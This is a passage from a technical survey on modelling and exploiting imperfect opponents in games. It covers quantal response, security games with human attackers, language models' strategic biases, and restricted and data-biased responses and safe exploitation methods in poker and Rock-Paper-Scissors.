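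In cognitive-hierarchy models, players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. If levels 0 and 1 are equally common, a level-2 player expects an average of about 42 and picks 28. The levels usually follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ. *General Social Agents* (2025) points out that someone has to set τ before the model can predict anything.

A level-k counterpart is predictable once the agent knows its level, but a wrong guess can be harmful. In Chicken, if level 0 tosses a coin, level 1 swerves, level 2 goes straight and level 3 swerves again. Two level-2 drivers crash because each expects the other to swerve. An observer also can't tell level 1 from level 3 by watching them drive. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) found the same problem in a negotiation game that other researchers had used to measure how deeply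 language models reason. In a simplified version, a level-1 player claims whatever level 0 leaves, so a level-2 player claims exactly what level 0 did.

### Human attackers in security games

Some of the largest tests of strategies for playing against noisy human counterparts use security games. A defender divides a few guards among many targets, and an attacker who has observed how often each target is guarded picks one to attack. Level-k reasoning doesn't apply, because the attacker doesn't have to guess the defender's strategy.

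*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) describes an online game modeled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Subjects recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a task marketplace, played the attacker. Each chose one of eight gates to open after seeing the probability that one of three guards stood behind each gate and the points to gain or lose there. The paper estimates λ as 0.55 from 80 people who each played 35 games, and 0.76 from an earlier experiment. At λ = 0.76, a gate worth one point more than another attracts about twice as many attackers.

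New subjects then faced ten defender strategies under each of seven sets of payoffs. The strategies computed with either value of λ earned the defender significantly more than the maximin strategy in all seven sets. They also beat a strategy for perfectly rational attackers in six. They did significantly better than COBRA, an earlier method that guards against any near-optimal choice by the attacker, in five sets and roughly tied with it in two. Maximin did badly because it is designed for an attacker who wants to hurt the defender, while the subjects wanted points.

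Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, then tried to do without λ. Their method, MATCH, limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker makes a mistake. Let A\* be the attacker's expected payoff from its best target and D\* the defender's expected payoff if the attacker chooses that target. For every other target t that isn't fully guarded, MATCH requires

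$$D^* - D(t) \le \beta\,[A^* - A(t)].$$

With β = 1, an attacker who loses half a point by choosing the wrong gate can lower the defender's payoff by at most half a point. Setting β to 0 gives the same worst-case guarantee as maximin play, and a very large β gives the defender's strategy against a perfectly rational attacker.

Pita and colleagues had 363 subjects play 8,823 games under 104 sets of payoffs, and kept β at 1 throughout. In the 100 sets that were new, MATCH earned significantly more than the quantal-response strategy in 42 and significantly less in 6. A statistical test rejected the logit model's forecast of people's choices in 83 of the 100. They then refitted λ separately for 15 of the sets that MATCH had won and tested both strategies again. MATCH won 8 of the 15, and the rest showed no significant difference. Choosing the 15 from MATCH's wins favored it, but the test does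 show that a poor estimate of λ wasn't the quantal-response strategy's only problem.

The next year, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the noisy choice and changed what they assumed attackers wanted. People did not seem to calculate expected payoffs. The new model scored each target with a simple weighted sum,

$$-9.85\,x + 0.37\,R + 0.15\,P,$$

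where x is the probability that a guard is there, R the reward for success and P the (negative) penalty for getting caught. An extra ten percentage points of protection deterred attackers about as much as removing 2.7 points of reward. The researchers estimated the weights from only 33 people playing 10 games. By their test, the model's predictions fitted 51 percent of Pita and colleagues' 100 payoff sets, compared with 8 percent for ordinary quantal response.

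When Mechanical Turk workers played the attackers, the defender strategy computed from this model beat MATCH in 13 of 22 payoff sets, drew in 8 and lost in 1. Much of the advantage came from describing better what attackers wanted. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same scoring rule and tuned β, the lead shrank to five wins and three losses.

They also tested 27 current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. The experts were more precise than the online workers, with a fitted λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but still far from perfectly rational. Without any refitting, the strategy built for online workers earned more than the perfect-rationality strategy in all 22 sets, and significantly more in 19. Its lead over MATCH was only six to three. In a larger game with 24 targets, the strategy beat MATCH eight to three with the old weights and eleven to one with new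 weights fitted to 388 choices. These results favor fitting a model when there are relevant data, and limiting losses as MATCH does when there are few.

### How far to trust λ

A value of λ from one setting may be wrong in another. When Pita and colleagues refitted it for 15 payoff sets in the same eight-gate game, the estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. λ depends on the units of payoff, which is part of the problem. If the agent dividing 10 units had 100 to divide and still used λ = 1, its best offer would be about 4.5, less than 5 percent of the total instead of nearly 20 percent. Few designers would expect a tenfold increase in the stakes to make a careless counterpart that much more careful. Zhang and Sarkar avoid this by dividing payoffs by their range in each game before applying λ, but that assumes the size of the stakes makes no difference.

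Quantal response equilibrium assumes that each player adds a random error to the payoff of every action and then picks the action that looks best. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) raises a deeper problem by proving that if the errors may follow different distributions for different actions, the theory can fit any pattern of behavior in any finite game, as long as players use every action at least occasionally. The same is true if the errors share a distribution but may depend on one another. In both cases, the errors need only average zero.

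Goeree and colleagues explain how a player can choose the worse action most of the time and still fit the definition of a quantal response. Suppose one action has a payoff of 1, another has a payoff of 2, and the player always judges the second correctly. The player overestimates the first by 2 in 99 percent of cases and underestimates it by 198 in the rest, so the error averages zero. The player then chooses the worse action 99 percent of the time.

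They reply that almost everyone who uses the theory assumes independent errors with the same distribution for every action, as the logit form does. Under that assumption, a player with two actions can't choose the worse one more than half the time. Haile and colleagues agree that this makes the theory testable and recommend testing whether the same error distribution works across related games. The practical safeguard for a designer is to fit λ on some encounters and check the fitted model's predictions on others. The logit model often fails that check, as the security games showed.

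Broken software presents a different problem, because its errors may not depend on how much it loses by making them. Suppose an agent in Chicken can show the other driver in advance that it will always go straight. A driver with λ = 1 then goes straight about once in 8,100 encounters, since doing so lowers its payoff by 9. If one car in fifty has a jammed steering wheel and can't swerve, crashes are about 160 times as frequent. If the agent also loses 1,000 in a crash instead of 10, always going straight is still worth about 0.9 per encounter under the quantal model, but −19 with the jammed wheels. MATCH doesn't use λ, but it has the same weakness because it allows the defender large losses wherever the attacker would also lose a lot.

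A designer can deal with this by treating most counterparts as noisy and a small fraction as faulty. How much the faulty ones change the agent's strategy depends on how much harm they can do. In the division game with λ = 1, if a fifth of counterparts accept or reject at random, the agent's best offer falls only from 1.95 to 1.82. If that fifth rejects every offer instead, the best offer stays at 1.95, because no offer could have won those deals.

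### Language models as noisy players

Researchers have begun to fit these behavioral models to language models. *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests 22 language models on 13 games, using a cognitive hierarchy with logit noise in which players at higher levels are more precise. The reasoning models GPT-o1, GPT-o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 led in most games, but none led in all of them. Giving a model a persona also changed its estimated depth of reasoning, which for GPT-4o was greater with female traits than with male ones. The paper estimates the parameters separately for each game, so it doesn't provide a single λ that a designer could use elsewhere. *CHBench* (2025) describes language models' choices as a mixture of four levels of reasoning, from 0 to 3.

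Language models can reason much more deeply than that if they are told how their opponent reasons. Zhang and Sarkar designed four games in which different depths of reasoning lead to different actions, and tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro and two smaller models. When the prompt described the opponent's reasoning, the models responded accurately up to a depth of ten steps. Their accuracy fell sharply when they had to infer the depth from 30 noisy past choices. They usually misjudged the opponent's depth, then correctly computed the response to their mistaken estimate.

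Teo found that a family of older open models, Qwen 2.5, was less flexible. Each model seemed to have a fixed level that depended on its size. In a repeated game where players contribute to a shared fund, human contributions decline over the rounds, but the models' contributions held steady or rose. Changing settings such as the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, could partly reproduce the spread of human choices but not the reasoning behind them.

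*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against treating language models as simply noisy. Six models played a game in which one player wins more by matching the other's choice and the other wins more by not matching. In the symmetric version, each player should choose each action half the time. Models in the matching role did so when their choices were averaged over all versions of the prompt. But Gemma 4, when it reasoned before answering, chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies, and the other five did so almost as consistently. A designer who looked only at the averages would conclude that the models chose at random, but an opponent who knew the order of the list could predict nearly every choice.

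The models also did not become more precise as the stakes rose. With a fixed λ and unchanged beliefs, a player who chooses the better of two actions 60 percent of the time should choose it 98 percent of the time when all payoffs are ten times larger. In Foster's experiment, a tenfold increase in payoffs changed no model's average choices by more than 4.4 percentage points. A counterpart with fixed habits makes errors like these, and an agent would learn more about it by rewording its own messages and comparing the replies than by estimating λ.

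### What it costs to exploit noise

If the quantal model is right, an agent can earn more than its equilibrium payoff, but how much more depends on whether it accounts for the opponent's reactions. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of playing. In a quantal Nash equilibrium, the agent best-responds to the opponent's noisy play as if it were fixed, while the opponent responds quantally to the agent's strategy. In a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, the agent commits to the strategy that earns the most once the opponent has observed it and responded.

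The difference appears even in the game where Hider holds one coin in his left hand or two in his right. Suppose Hider has λ = 1 and knows how often Chooser picks each hand.

| Chooser's strategy | Picks left | Expected coins from noisy Hider | Guaranteed expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary equilibrium | 67% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Quantal Nash | 44% | 0.667 | 0.436 |
| Quantal Stackelberg | 56% | 0.695 | 0.555 |

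If Chooser plays her ordinary equilibrium strategy, Hider is indifferent and uses each hand half the time, which gives her a reason to pick right more often. As she does, he hides coins in his left hand more often. In the quantal Nash equilibrium, she has shifted so far that she no longer profits and has no reason to shift further, and she is more exposed to a Hider who doesn't make mistakes. With the Stackelberg strategy, she shifts less and keeps a small gain.

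Milec and colleagues prove that computing the Stackelberg strategy in games with several moves is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. For large games, they adapt counterfactual regret minimization, the method behind several strong poker programs. The program starts with random play and goes through the game repeatedly. At each decision, it records every action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the current strategy, and then shifts probability toward the actions with the most regret. Normally both sides learn this way, but Milec and colleagues replace one side with a quantal response to the learner's latest strategy. In more than 20,000 test games, this led to a quantal Nash equilibrium every time.

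They also tried a restricted version, in which the opponent gives a quantal response with some probability and a best response otherwise, so that the agent prepares for both. They compared the methods on a seven-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game with almost 100 million possible sequences of play. Against the noisy opponent, the approximate equilibrium strategy earned 1.19 above the value of the game, and its exploitability was 0.12. The quantal Nash strategy earned 2.36 above the value but had an exploitability of 4.05. The restricted version did slightly better on both measures, at 2.41 and 3.85. Compared with the equilibrium strategy, it gains about 1.2 when the model of the opponent is right and can lose about 3.7 more when the model is wrong. If every opponent either fits the model or plays the perfect counter-strategy, the restricted strategy is worth using only if at least three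 quarters of them fit.

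## How can an agent profit from a flawed opponent without exposing itself?

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy keeps the agent safe but usually earns little from an opponent's mistakes. To earn more, the agent needs a model of the opponent and some protection in case the model is wrong.

### The reluctant duelist

In 1956 the economist Daniel Ellsberg attacked the advice to play maximin strategies in zero-sum games. He thought it suited only a "reluctant duelist", someone who is forced to fight and wants only to lose as little as possible. A player who wants to win, and has reason to think the opponent plays badly, should try to exploit the opponent's mistakes.

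Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger gave one justification for equilibrium play in 1995, but it requires both players to know that the other is rational and what the other believes. That doesn't help an agent whose opponent may be flawed. A theorem from July 2026 needs less. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, ask which actions are plausible for each player, both in the full game and in every smaller game that results from removing some actions. They impose two conditions:

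- There must be a single belief about the opponent to which all of a player's plausible actions are best responses.
- Plausible actions must stay plausible when the players discard implausible ones.

In almost every two-player zero-sum game, only one answer meets both conditions. The plausible actions are exactly the ones that players use with positive probability in the Nash equilibrium, a set that game theorists call the equilibrium's support. The theorem says nothing about how often to use each of them. An agent can therefore exploit a flawed opponent by changing the probabilities within the support, but no action outside the support is ever plausible. (With general-sum payoffs, several answers may meet the conditions, or none.)

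This limit makes sense only if the opponent can anticipate the agent's play and respond to it. Suppose that Chooser, instead of picking one of Hider's hands, may take a side bet that pays her 3 coins if he has used his right hand and costs her 3 if he has used his left. In equilibrium he uses his left hand two-thirds of the time, so the bet would lose her 1 coin on average and she never takes it. But against a Hider who always uses his right hand, the bet earns 3 coins, while picking the right hand earns only 2. The theorem rules out the bet because a Hider who expected it would switch to his left hand. A broken program wouldn't switch, so Ellsberg's complaint still holds when the agent has strong evidence that its opponent is broken.

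### Why a best response is brittle

The obvious way to exploit an opponent is to model it and play the best response to the model, but this means committing fully to exploiting even a tiny flaw. If Hider uses his right hand 34 percent of the time instead of a third, Chooser's best response is to pick right every time. She gains about 0.013 coins per game and risks losing two thirds of a coin.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling measured how much this matters in two-player limit Texas Hold'em in their 2007 paper *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. In this game, each player has two private cards, both players share five more, and all bets have a fixed size. The game has almost 10^18 states, so they grouped similar hands and did their calculations on a simplified game with about 6.45 billion states.

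Researchers typically watched a poker program play 5 million hands against a player that called and raised at random. They counted how often the program took each action in each situation, and assumed it would call in situations that never came up. They then computed the best response to these frequencies, called a frequentist best response, for each of seven programs. They played each response against all seven programs and against an eighth that used an approximate equilibrium strategy.

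The reported winnings are in millibets per hand, where a millibet is a thousandth of the fixed bet in the first two rounds. A player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets per hand. If two typical programs differ by 10 millibets per hand, they must play more than a million hands before the better one is 95 percent certain to be ahead.

One program, A60, was a failed attempt at an exploitive strategy. The best response to A60 won 2,170 millibets per hand against it, while the equilibrium strategy won only 93. But that best response lost to every other program, by an average of 472, whereas the equilibrium strategy lost to none of them. Even A60, by far the easiest program to exploit, beat all six of the best responses that Johanson and colleagues had designed for other programs.

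Small errors in the model of the opponent also reduced winnings. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and the same simplified game, and differed only in how long the method had run. Against S1239, the best response to S1239 won 106, while the best response to S1399 won 75, about 30 percent less.

### Putting a limit on the loss

Three years earlier, McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, had proposed deciding in advance how much the agent may risk. If V is the agent's safety value and ε its loss budget, a strategy x is ε-safe when

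$$u(x,y) \ge V - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every opposing strategy } y.$$

Of the strategies that pass this test, the agent picks the one that earns the most against its model of the opponent, called its ε-safe best response. A budget of zero allows only maximin strategies, and a large enough budget allows the ordinary best response.

McCracken and Bowling wanted to protect agents against opponents that no model can capture, especially those that model the agent in return. An opponent that knows how the agent learns can predict its next move and beat it. They added a loss budget, which changed with a program's results, to 24 programs from a Rock-Paper-Scissors contest, all of which tried to predict their opponents. Each program played 1,000 games against every other contestant, with and without the budget. The budget significantly raised the scores of 15 programs and significantly lowered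 none. Five had negative total scores without it, and none did with it. The contest also included a player that chose at random, which is the equilibrium strategy. It was perfectly safe but came only 20th out of 25.

Finding ε-safe best responses directly was too slow for poker, so Johanson and colleagues modified the game instead. Before each hand, a coin flip that the agent can't see determines how the opponent plays. With probability p, the opponent must follow the model for the whole hand. Otherwise, it can play freely. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this game is its restricted Nash response, and p is the model weight. A weight of 0 gives an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and a weight of 1 gives a best response to the model. An ordinary equilibrium solver can solve the modified game, and did so in less than a day on one processor.

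The restricted Nash response resembles Ganzfried's safe equilibrium, with the model in place of the rational counterpart and 1 − p in place of q. When the opponent is free, it does its worst, so the agent's strategy x maximizes

$$p\,u(x,m) + (1-p)\,\big[V - \text{exploitability}(x)\big],$$

where m is the model. Now suppose some other strategy earned more against the model without being more exploitable. It would score higher on this formula, so x could not have been the maximum. A restricted Nash response is therefore always an ε-safe best response, with ε equal to its own exploitability. No strategy that is equally safe does better against the model.

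The formula also limits how much the agent can risk. An ordinary equilibrium strategy scores at least V, so the restricted response must too. Its exploitability is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times what it gains from the model. The agent can risk no more than it stands to gain when p = 0.5, but up to nine times that gain when p = 0.9.

### An opponent who plays too much Rock

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and an agent models its opponent as playing Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing Paper earns 0.25 per game on average if the model is right, but loses every game if the opponent switches to always playing Scissors.

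With a model weight of 3/4, the model produces Rock in 37.5 percent of all games, and Paper and Scissors in 18.75 percent each. The free opponent decides the remaining 25 percent. It never adds Rock, which already makes up more than a third of games. It plays enough Scissors to bring their total to a third, and plays Paper the rest of the time. Rock and Paper then each earn the agent about 0.04 per game on average, while Scissors loses, so the agent uses only Rock and Paper. To keep the free opponent indifferent between Paper, which beats Rock, and Scissors, which beats Paper but loses to Rock, the agent must play Paper twice as often as Rock.

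| Model weight p | Agent's Rock, Paper, Scissors | Gain against the model | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Above 8/9 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle strategy makes two thirds of the largest possible gain with one third of the exploitability of all Paper, because keeping some Rock protects the agent against Scissors. Switching to all Paper adds only 0.083 to the gain. Johanson and colleagues got curves with the same shape in poker when they plotted gain against exploitability for many values of p. Small increases in exploitability brought most of the gain at first, but the last part of the gain required a much larger increase.

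The strategy in this example jumps at two values of p and stays the same between them. An agent with a loss budget of 0.1 would need a strategy between those in the first two rows. It can play the middle strategy three times in ten and the equilibrium otherwise, which gains 0.05.

A simpler method is to choose randomly between the equilibrium strategy and the full best response. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) uses this as a baseline and notes that both gain and exploitability rise linearly with the probability of playing the best response. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, an agent that plays the best response, always Paper, a third of the time and its equilibrium strategy otherwise has an exploitability of 0.333, the same as the middle strategy, but gains only 0.083, half as much. The random mix includes all of the best response's departures from equilibrium in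 the same proportion, even those that add a lot of exploitability for little gain. A restricted response starts with the departures that gain the most for the exploitability they add.

### How restricted responses did at the poker table

Johanson and colleagues then computed a restricted response to each of the seven programs, choosing p so that each response's exploitability in the simplified game was about 100 millibets per hand. They played these responses in the full game against the same eight programs. The results for the equilibrium strategy and the two responses to A60 are below, in millibets per hand.

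| Agent's strategy | Against A60 | Against A80 | Against PsOpti4 | Against the equilibrium program | Average of all except A60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −442 | −620 | −472 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | −22 | −17 | −45 | 7 |
| Equilibrium | 93 | 41 | 36 | 0 | 51 |

The restricted response won six times as much from A60 as the equilibrium strategy did, and its worst result was a loss of 45. Here too, choosing between strategies at random does much worse. An agent that used the full best response in 24 percent of hands and the equilibrium strategy in the rest would also win about 582 from A60, but it would lose an average of 72 to the other opponents, whereas the restricted response won an average of 7 from them.

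When the model is wrong, the restricted response still wins less than the equilibrium strategy, which averaged 51 against the same programs. If the opponent is either A60 or one of the others at random, the restricted response wins more on average than the equilibrium strategy when the chance of meeting A60 is above about 8 percent. Above 23 percent, the full best response wins even more on average, because A60 plays so badly. That calculation ignores opponents that set out to exploit the agent, and a full best response can lose thousands of millibets per hand to them.

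Restricted responses also worked better when the model was slightly wrong. The response to S1399 won 105 against S1239, only 6 less than the response designed for S1239. The agent gave up less by being careful against programs with modest flaws. Against PsOpti6, the best response won 330 and the restricted response won 234.

An agent will rarely have a model of the exact program it meets, so Johanson and colleagues gave one player four restricted responses and another the four corresponding best responses. Each player favored whichever response had earned the most so far. In matches of 1,000 hands against the four programs they had modeled, both players won more on average than the equilibrium strategy, but the player with best responses owed all of its success to one very weak opponent, A80. Against two competition programs that other people had written and neither player had a model for,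 the player with restricted responses won more than the equilibrium strategy did, and the one with best responses did badly.

### Trusting the model only where there are data

A single model weight treats every part of the model as equally reliable. In poker this is never true, because the agent sees the opening decision in every hand but may see a particular late decision only once or not at all. Johanson and Bowling traced three problems with restricted responses to this assumption. Their test opponent, Orange, was a slightly too aggressive program that no strategy using the same simplified game could beat by more than 28 millibets per hand.

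The first was overfitting. As p rose, the responses won more and more against the model of Orange, but beyond some point they won less against Orange itself, because the agent was exploiting chance patterns in the data.

Restricted responses also needed a lot of data. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the agent both easier to exploit and worse at exploiting Orange. An agent with so little data did better playing its equilibrium strategy.

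The third problem was the source of the data. A million games of Orange playing against itself showed how Orange normally plays, but they were useless because many situations never came up. In those situations, the model defaulted to predicting that Orange would call. The random caller and raiser was a better training partner because it never folded, so Orange faced many more situations.

Their solution, the data-biased response, gives each decision its own model weight. If the agent has seen the opponent make a decision n times, one of their formulas sets the weight to

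$$P_{\max}\,\frac{n}{s+n},$$

where P_max is a cap and s controls how quickly trust grows. At a decision the agent has never seen, the weight is zero and the opponent is free to do its worst, so the agent plays safe there. The formula has a neat interpretation when P_max is 1. It is as if the agent added s imaginary observations to its n real ones and let its worst enemy choose what they were.

With s = 1, the responses didn't overfit even when P_max was 1. A version that gave the model full weight after a single observation did overfit, so guesses about unseen situations weren't the only cause. Another version, which raised the weight steadily over the first ten observations, worked with any amount of data. With a hundred or a thousand games, the agent gained very little, but it became barely more exploitable as long as P_max was below 1. It could even learn something useful from games Orange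 played against itself.

A designer should still be careful with s = 1 in a game with few decisions. If an opponent in Rock-Paper-Scissors plays Rock six times in twelve games, and Paper and Scissors three times each, the formula with P_max = 1 gives a weight of 12/13. That is above 8/9, so the agent would always play Paper. But a player who chooses uniformly at random will play Rock at least six times in twelve games about 18 percent of the time. A larger s or a lower cap would keep the agent from always playing Paper in this case.

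In *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, Johanson (2016) describes how his group later used data-biased responses. They sorted the opponents they expected into types, prepared a response to each type in advance, and switched between these during play.

### Larger games and less data

The original method goes through the whole simplified game on every pass. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, follow one randomly chosen line of play per pass, which gives a good strategy sooner. In their tests on four small games, weights between 0.5 and 0.8 brought a noticeable gain for little extra exploitability. They suggest using weights above 0.9 only when exploiting the opponent matters much more than safety. In three of the four games, raising the weight from 0.97 to 1 had a particularly large effect on the trade-off.

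They also tried the method in Texas Hold'em with only about 20,000 observed games per opponent. That is too few to count frequencies in each situation, so they trained a decision tree, a simple machine-learning model, to predict the opponent's action from five features such as its seat and how much it had bet. They used a weight of 0.75 throughout. Against Poki, a program that followed hand-written rules, their equilibrium strategy won 191 millibets per hand and the restricted response won 482. Against Sparbot, which played close to equilibrium, the figures were 46 and 61, and the difference wasn't significant. A model built from little data can therefore increase winnings substantially, provided the opponent has large flaws.

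Some games are too big to solve in advance even after simplification, so programs look a few moves ahead during play and estimate the value of the positions beyond that. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2024) combines this search with restricted responses. The program assumes that the opponent follows the model, with some probability, only within the moves it looks ahead. Its estimates of later positions are based on perfect play by both sides, so the agent doesn't need new estimates for every opponent.

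The hard part was keeping the agent safe. When a search program solves one part of a game separately, it adds an artificial structure at the start of that part so that the solution fits safely with the rest of its strategy. Milec and colleagues found that the usual structures fail when the opponent is flawed, and that the smallest one that works must track every line of play from the start of the game to the current position.

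In Leduc Hold'em, a much smaller form of poker, the method made more than half of the possible gain with almost no exploitability. That was over twice as much as any equilibrium strategy could make against the same opponents. At p = 0.5, the agent's exploitability could in theory have been as large as its gain, but it rarely reached a tenth of that gain. A version that exploits its model of the opponent without limiting the agent's own exploitability also played SlumBot, a strong public program for no-limit Texas Hold'em. It won 1,774 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, compared with 1,388 for an earlier method.

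## How should an agent adjust as it learns about an opponent?

Johanson's group usually watched a poker program play millions of hands before computing a response to it. An agent facing an unfamiliar opponent has to learn during the match, and the opponent can influence what the agent learns.

Suppose an agent plays its equilibrium strategy in Rock-Paper-Scissors for 100 games while counting the opponent's choices, and from then on plays the best response to the count. An opponent who knows this can play Rock in all 100 games and expect to break even, because the equilibrium strategy earns 0 on average against Rock. The agent then starts playing Paper, and the opponent switches to Scissors. Paper stays the best response until the count contains half as many Scissors as Rocks, so the opponent wins about 50 games in a row. After that, the opponent can keep winning by keeping the same count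 and using it to predict the agent's next move.

### A loss budget that changes with the results

A fixed loss budget is a clumsy protection against this trick. An agent that may fall 0.1 below its safety value in each game can lose 0.1 in every game, and the same limit keeps it from earning much against an opponent who really is weak. McCracken and Bowling therefore update the budget after each game:

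$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + f(t+1) + u(x_t,a_t) - V.$$

Here x_t is the agent's mixed strategy in game t, a_t is the opponent's action, u is the agent's expected payoff and V is its safety value. The opponent's action adds to the budget when it gives the agent an expected payoff above V and reduces the budget when that payoff is below V. The agent also gets a small allowance f(t) for every game. McCracken and Bowling set it to β/t, where β is the furthest the agent can fall below V in one game.

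In Rock-Paper-Scissors, β is 1, so the allowances are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The first budget is 1, which is enough to play Paper for certain. If the opponent plays Rock, the budget rises to 1 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.5 and the agent can keep playing Paper. If the opponent plays Scissors, the budget falls to 1 + 1/2 − 1 = 0.5 and the agent has to mix in other actions. No matter how the opponent plays, the agent's total expected loss can't exceed the sum of the allowances, which is about 7.5 over 1,000 games. The average loss per game approaches zero as the match gets longer.

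In the Rock-Paper-Scissors contest, a middling program called RussRocker4 lost 519 and 530 points to the two strongest programs in matches of 1,000 games. With the changing budget, it lost 14 and 6 points to them and still won 992 points from the weakest program.

McCracken and Bowling also tried Hedge, a standard learning algorithm. It chose at random between the equilibrium strategy and the program's own move, favoring whichever had done better so far. Hedge significantly raised the scores of 12 of the 24 programs but significantly lowered those of five of the stronger ones. Sixteen programs scored significantly higher with the loss budget than with Hedge, and only one scored significantly lower. This is partly because Hedge can only mix its two options, and such mixtures gain less for the same risk. However, unlike the loss budget, Hedge is guaranteed to do about as well in the long run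 as the program's own moves would have done.

An agent can have both kinds of protection at once. *Best of Both* proves that an agent can keep its total loss relative to a safe strategy of its choice below a constant, however long the match is, while its shortfall relative to the best fixed strategy grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of games. The agent needs to see only its own earnings, not what its other actions would have earned.

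### Paying for risks with the opponent's mistakes

All these methods can leave the agent slightly worse off on average than if it had played its equilibrium strategy throughout. In 2011, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm conjectured that an agent can't exploit an opponent without taking this risk. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015) disproved their conjecture. In that paper, they describe an agent that takes risks only after the opponent has made mistakes that make up for the possible loss.

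They call such a mistake a gift. The opponent gives one by playing a strategy that isn't a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the agent's. If the agent is playing that equilibrium strategy, it earns more than V on average without taking any risk.

In the game where Chooser picks one of Hider's hands, her equilibrium strategy is to pick left two times in three, which earns 2/3 of a coin on average. If Hider carelessly puts one coin in his left hand and also two in his right, that strategy earns 4/3 on average, so he has given her a gift of 2/3. She can risk that gift in the next game by picking right with certainty, a strategy whose exploitability is exactly 2/3. Even if Hider predicts this and leaves his right hand empty, she will still have averaged 2/3 per game over the two games.

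But a Hider who holds two coins in his right hand every time gives her no gifts. Her equilibrium strategy earns only 2/3 against him too, so she has no extra winnings to risk on exploiting him. Opponents can never give gifts in Rock-Paper-Scissors either, because its only equilibrium strategy earns 0 against every opponent, including one who always plays Rock. McCracken and Bowling's agent can exploit that opponent only because of its allowance.

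In games like these, an agent must accept some risk to gain anything. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) calculates this tradeoff in Matching Pennies, where one player wins 1 if the two choices match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose that player best-responds to its belief about the other with probability λ and otherwise plays its equilibrium strategy. It earns 1 − λ less than it could have if the belief is right, and 1 + λ less if the belief is completely wrong. The two shortfalls always add up to 2, and no other strategy can reduce one without increasing the other.

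### Why luck doesn't count

It isn't safe for an agent to apply the same idea to its actual winnings and risk only what it has already won, because it may have won by luck. Suppose the agent plays its equilibrium strategy in one game of Rock-Paper-Scissors and, if it wins, stakes the point by playing Paper in the next. An opponent who knows this will answer with Scissors, leaving the agent with 0. If the agent ties or loses the first game, it plays the equilibrium strategy again and expects to end with 0 or −1, respectively. The three cases are equally likely, so the agent loses a third of a point on average.

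The safe rule counts only what the agent's strategy would have won on average against the opponent's action. The running total of gifts, k, starts at 0 and changes by

$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(x_t,a_t) - V,$$

which is McCracken and Bowling's rule without the allowance. In each game, the agent may play any strategy whose exploitability is at most k. The total therefore never falls below zero, and after T games

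$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x_t,a_t) = TV + k_{T+1} \ge TV.$$

So over a match of T rounds, the agent's expected total payoff is at least T times its safety value, even if the match is short. McCracken and Bowling could guarantee the safety value only as an average over infinitely many rounds.

Gifts are harder to count in poker because one hand shows only a small part of the opponent's strategy. After each hand, the agent assumes the opponent would have made the most damaging move in every situation that didn't arise, so only the actions and cards it saw can raise the total number of gifts it counts. This version of the rule requires the agent to see the opponent's cards after every hand.

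### When the agent has only an approximate equilibrium

Two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, so a program can play only an approximate equilibrium strategy, which is somewhat exploitable. Because that strategy's worst expected payoff is below the value of the game, V, an agent that starts with it can't guarantee V. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) therefore replaces V with the worst expected payoff of the agent's starting strategy. The agent counts anything above that baseline as a gift and guarantees an expected payoff no lower than the baseline.

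They adapted three of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms and tested them on enlarged versions of Kuhn poker. In the original game, two players each put in one chip and get one card from a deck of three, and there is a single bet to make or call. Calling a bet with the lowest card is an obvious gift, since that card can't win. One enlarged version has six cards. The agent always acted first, which loses an average of 0.061 per hand in equilibrium. The table shows its average winnings per hand over 1,000-hand matches, starting from a nearly exact equilibrium strategy.

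| What the agent does with gifts | Random opponent | Opponent close to equilibrium | Random for 100 hands, then best-responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.141 | −0.038 | −0.041 |
| Saves them to exploit fully near the end | 0.172 | −0.037 | −0.042 |
| Exploits fully whenever it can afford to | 0.202 | −0.037 | −0.040 |
| Risks up to the current total in every hand | 0.270 | −0.036 | −0.035 |

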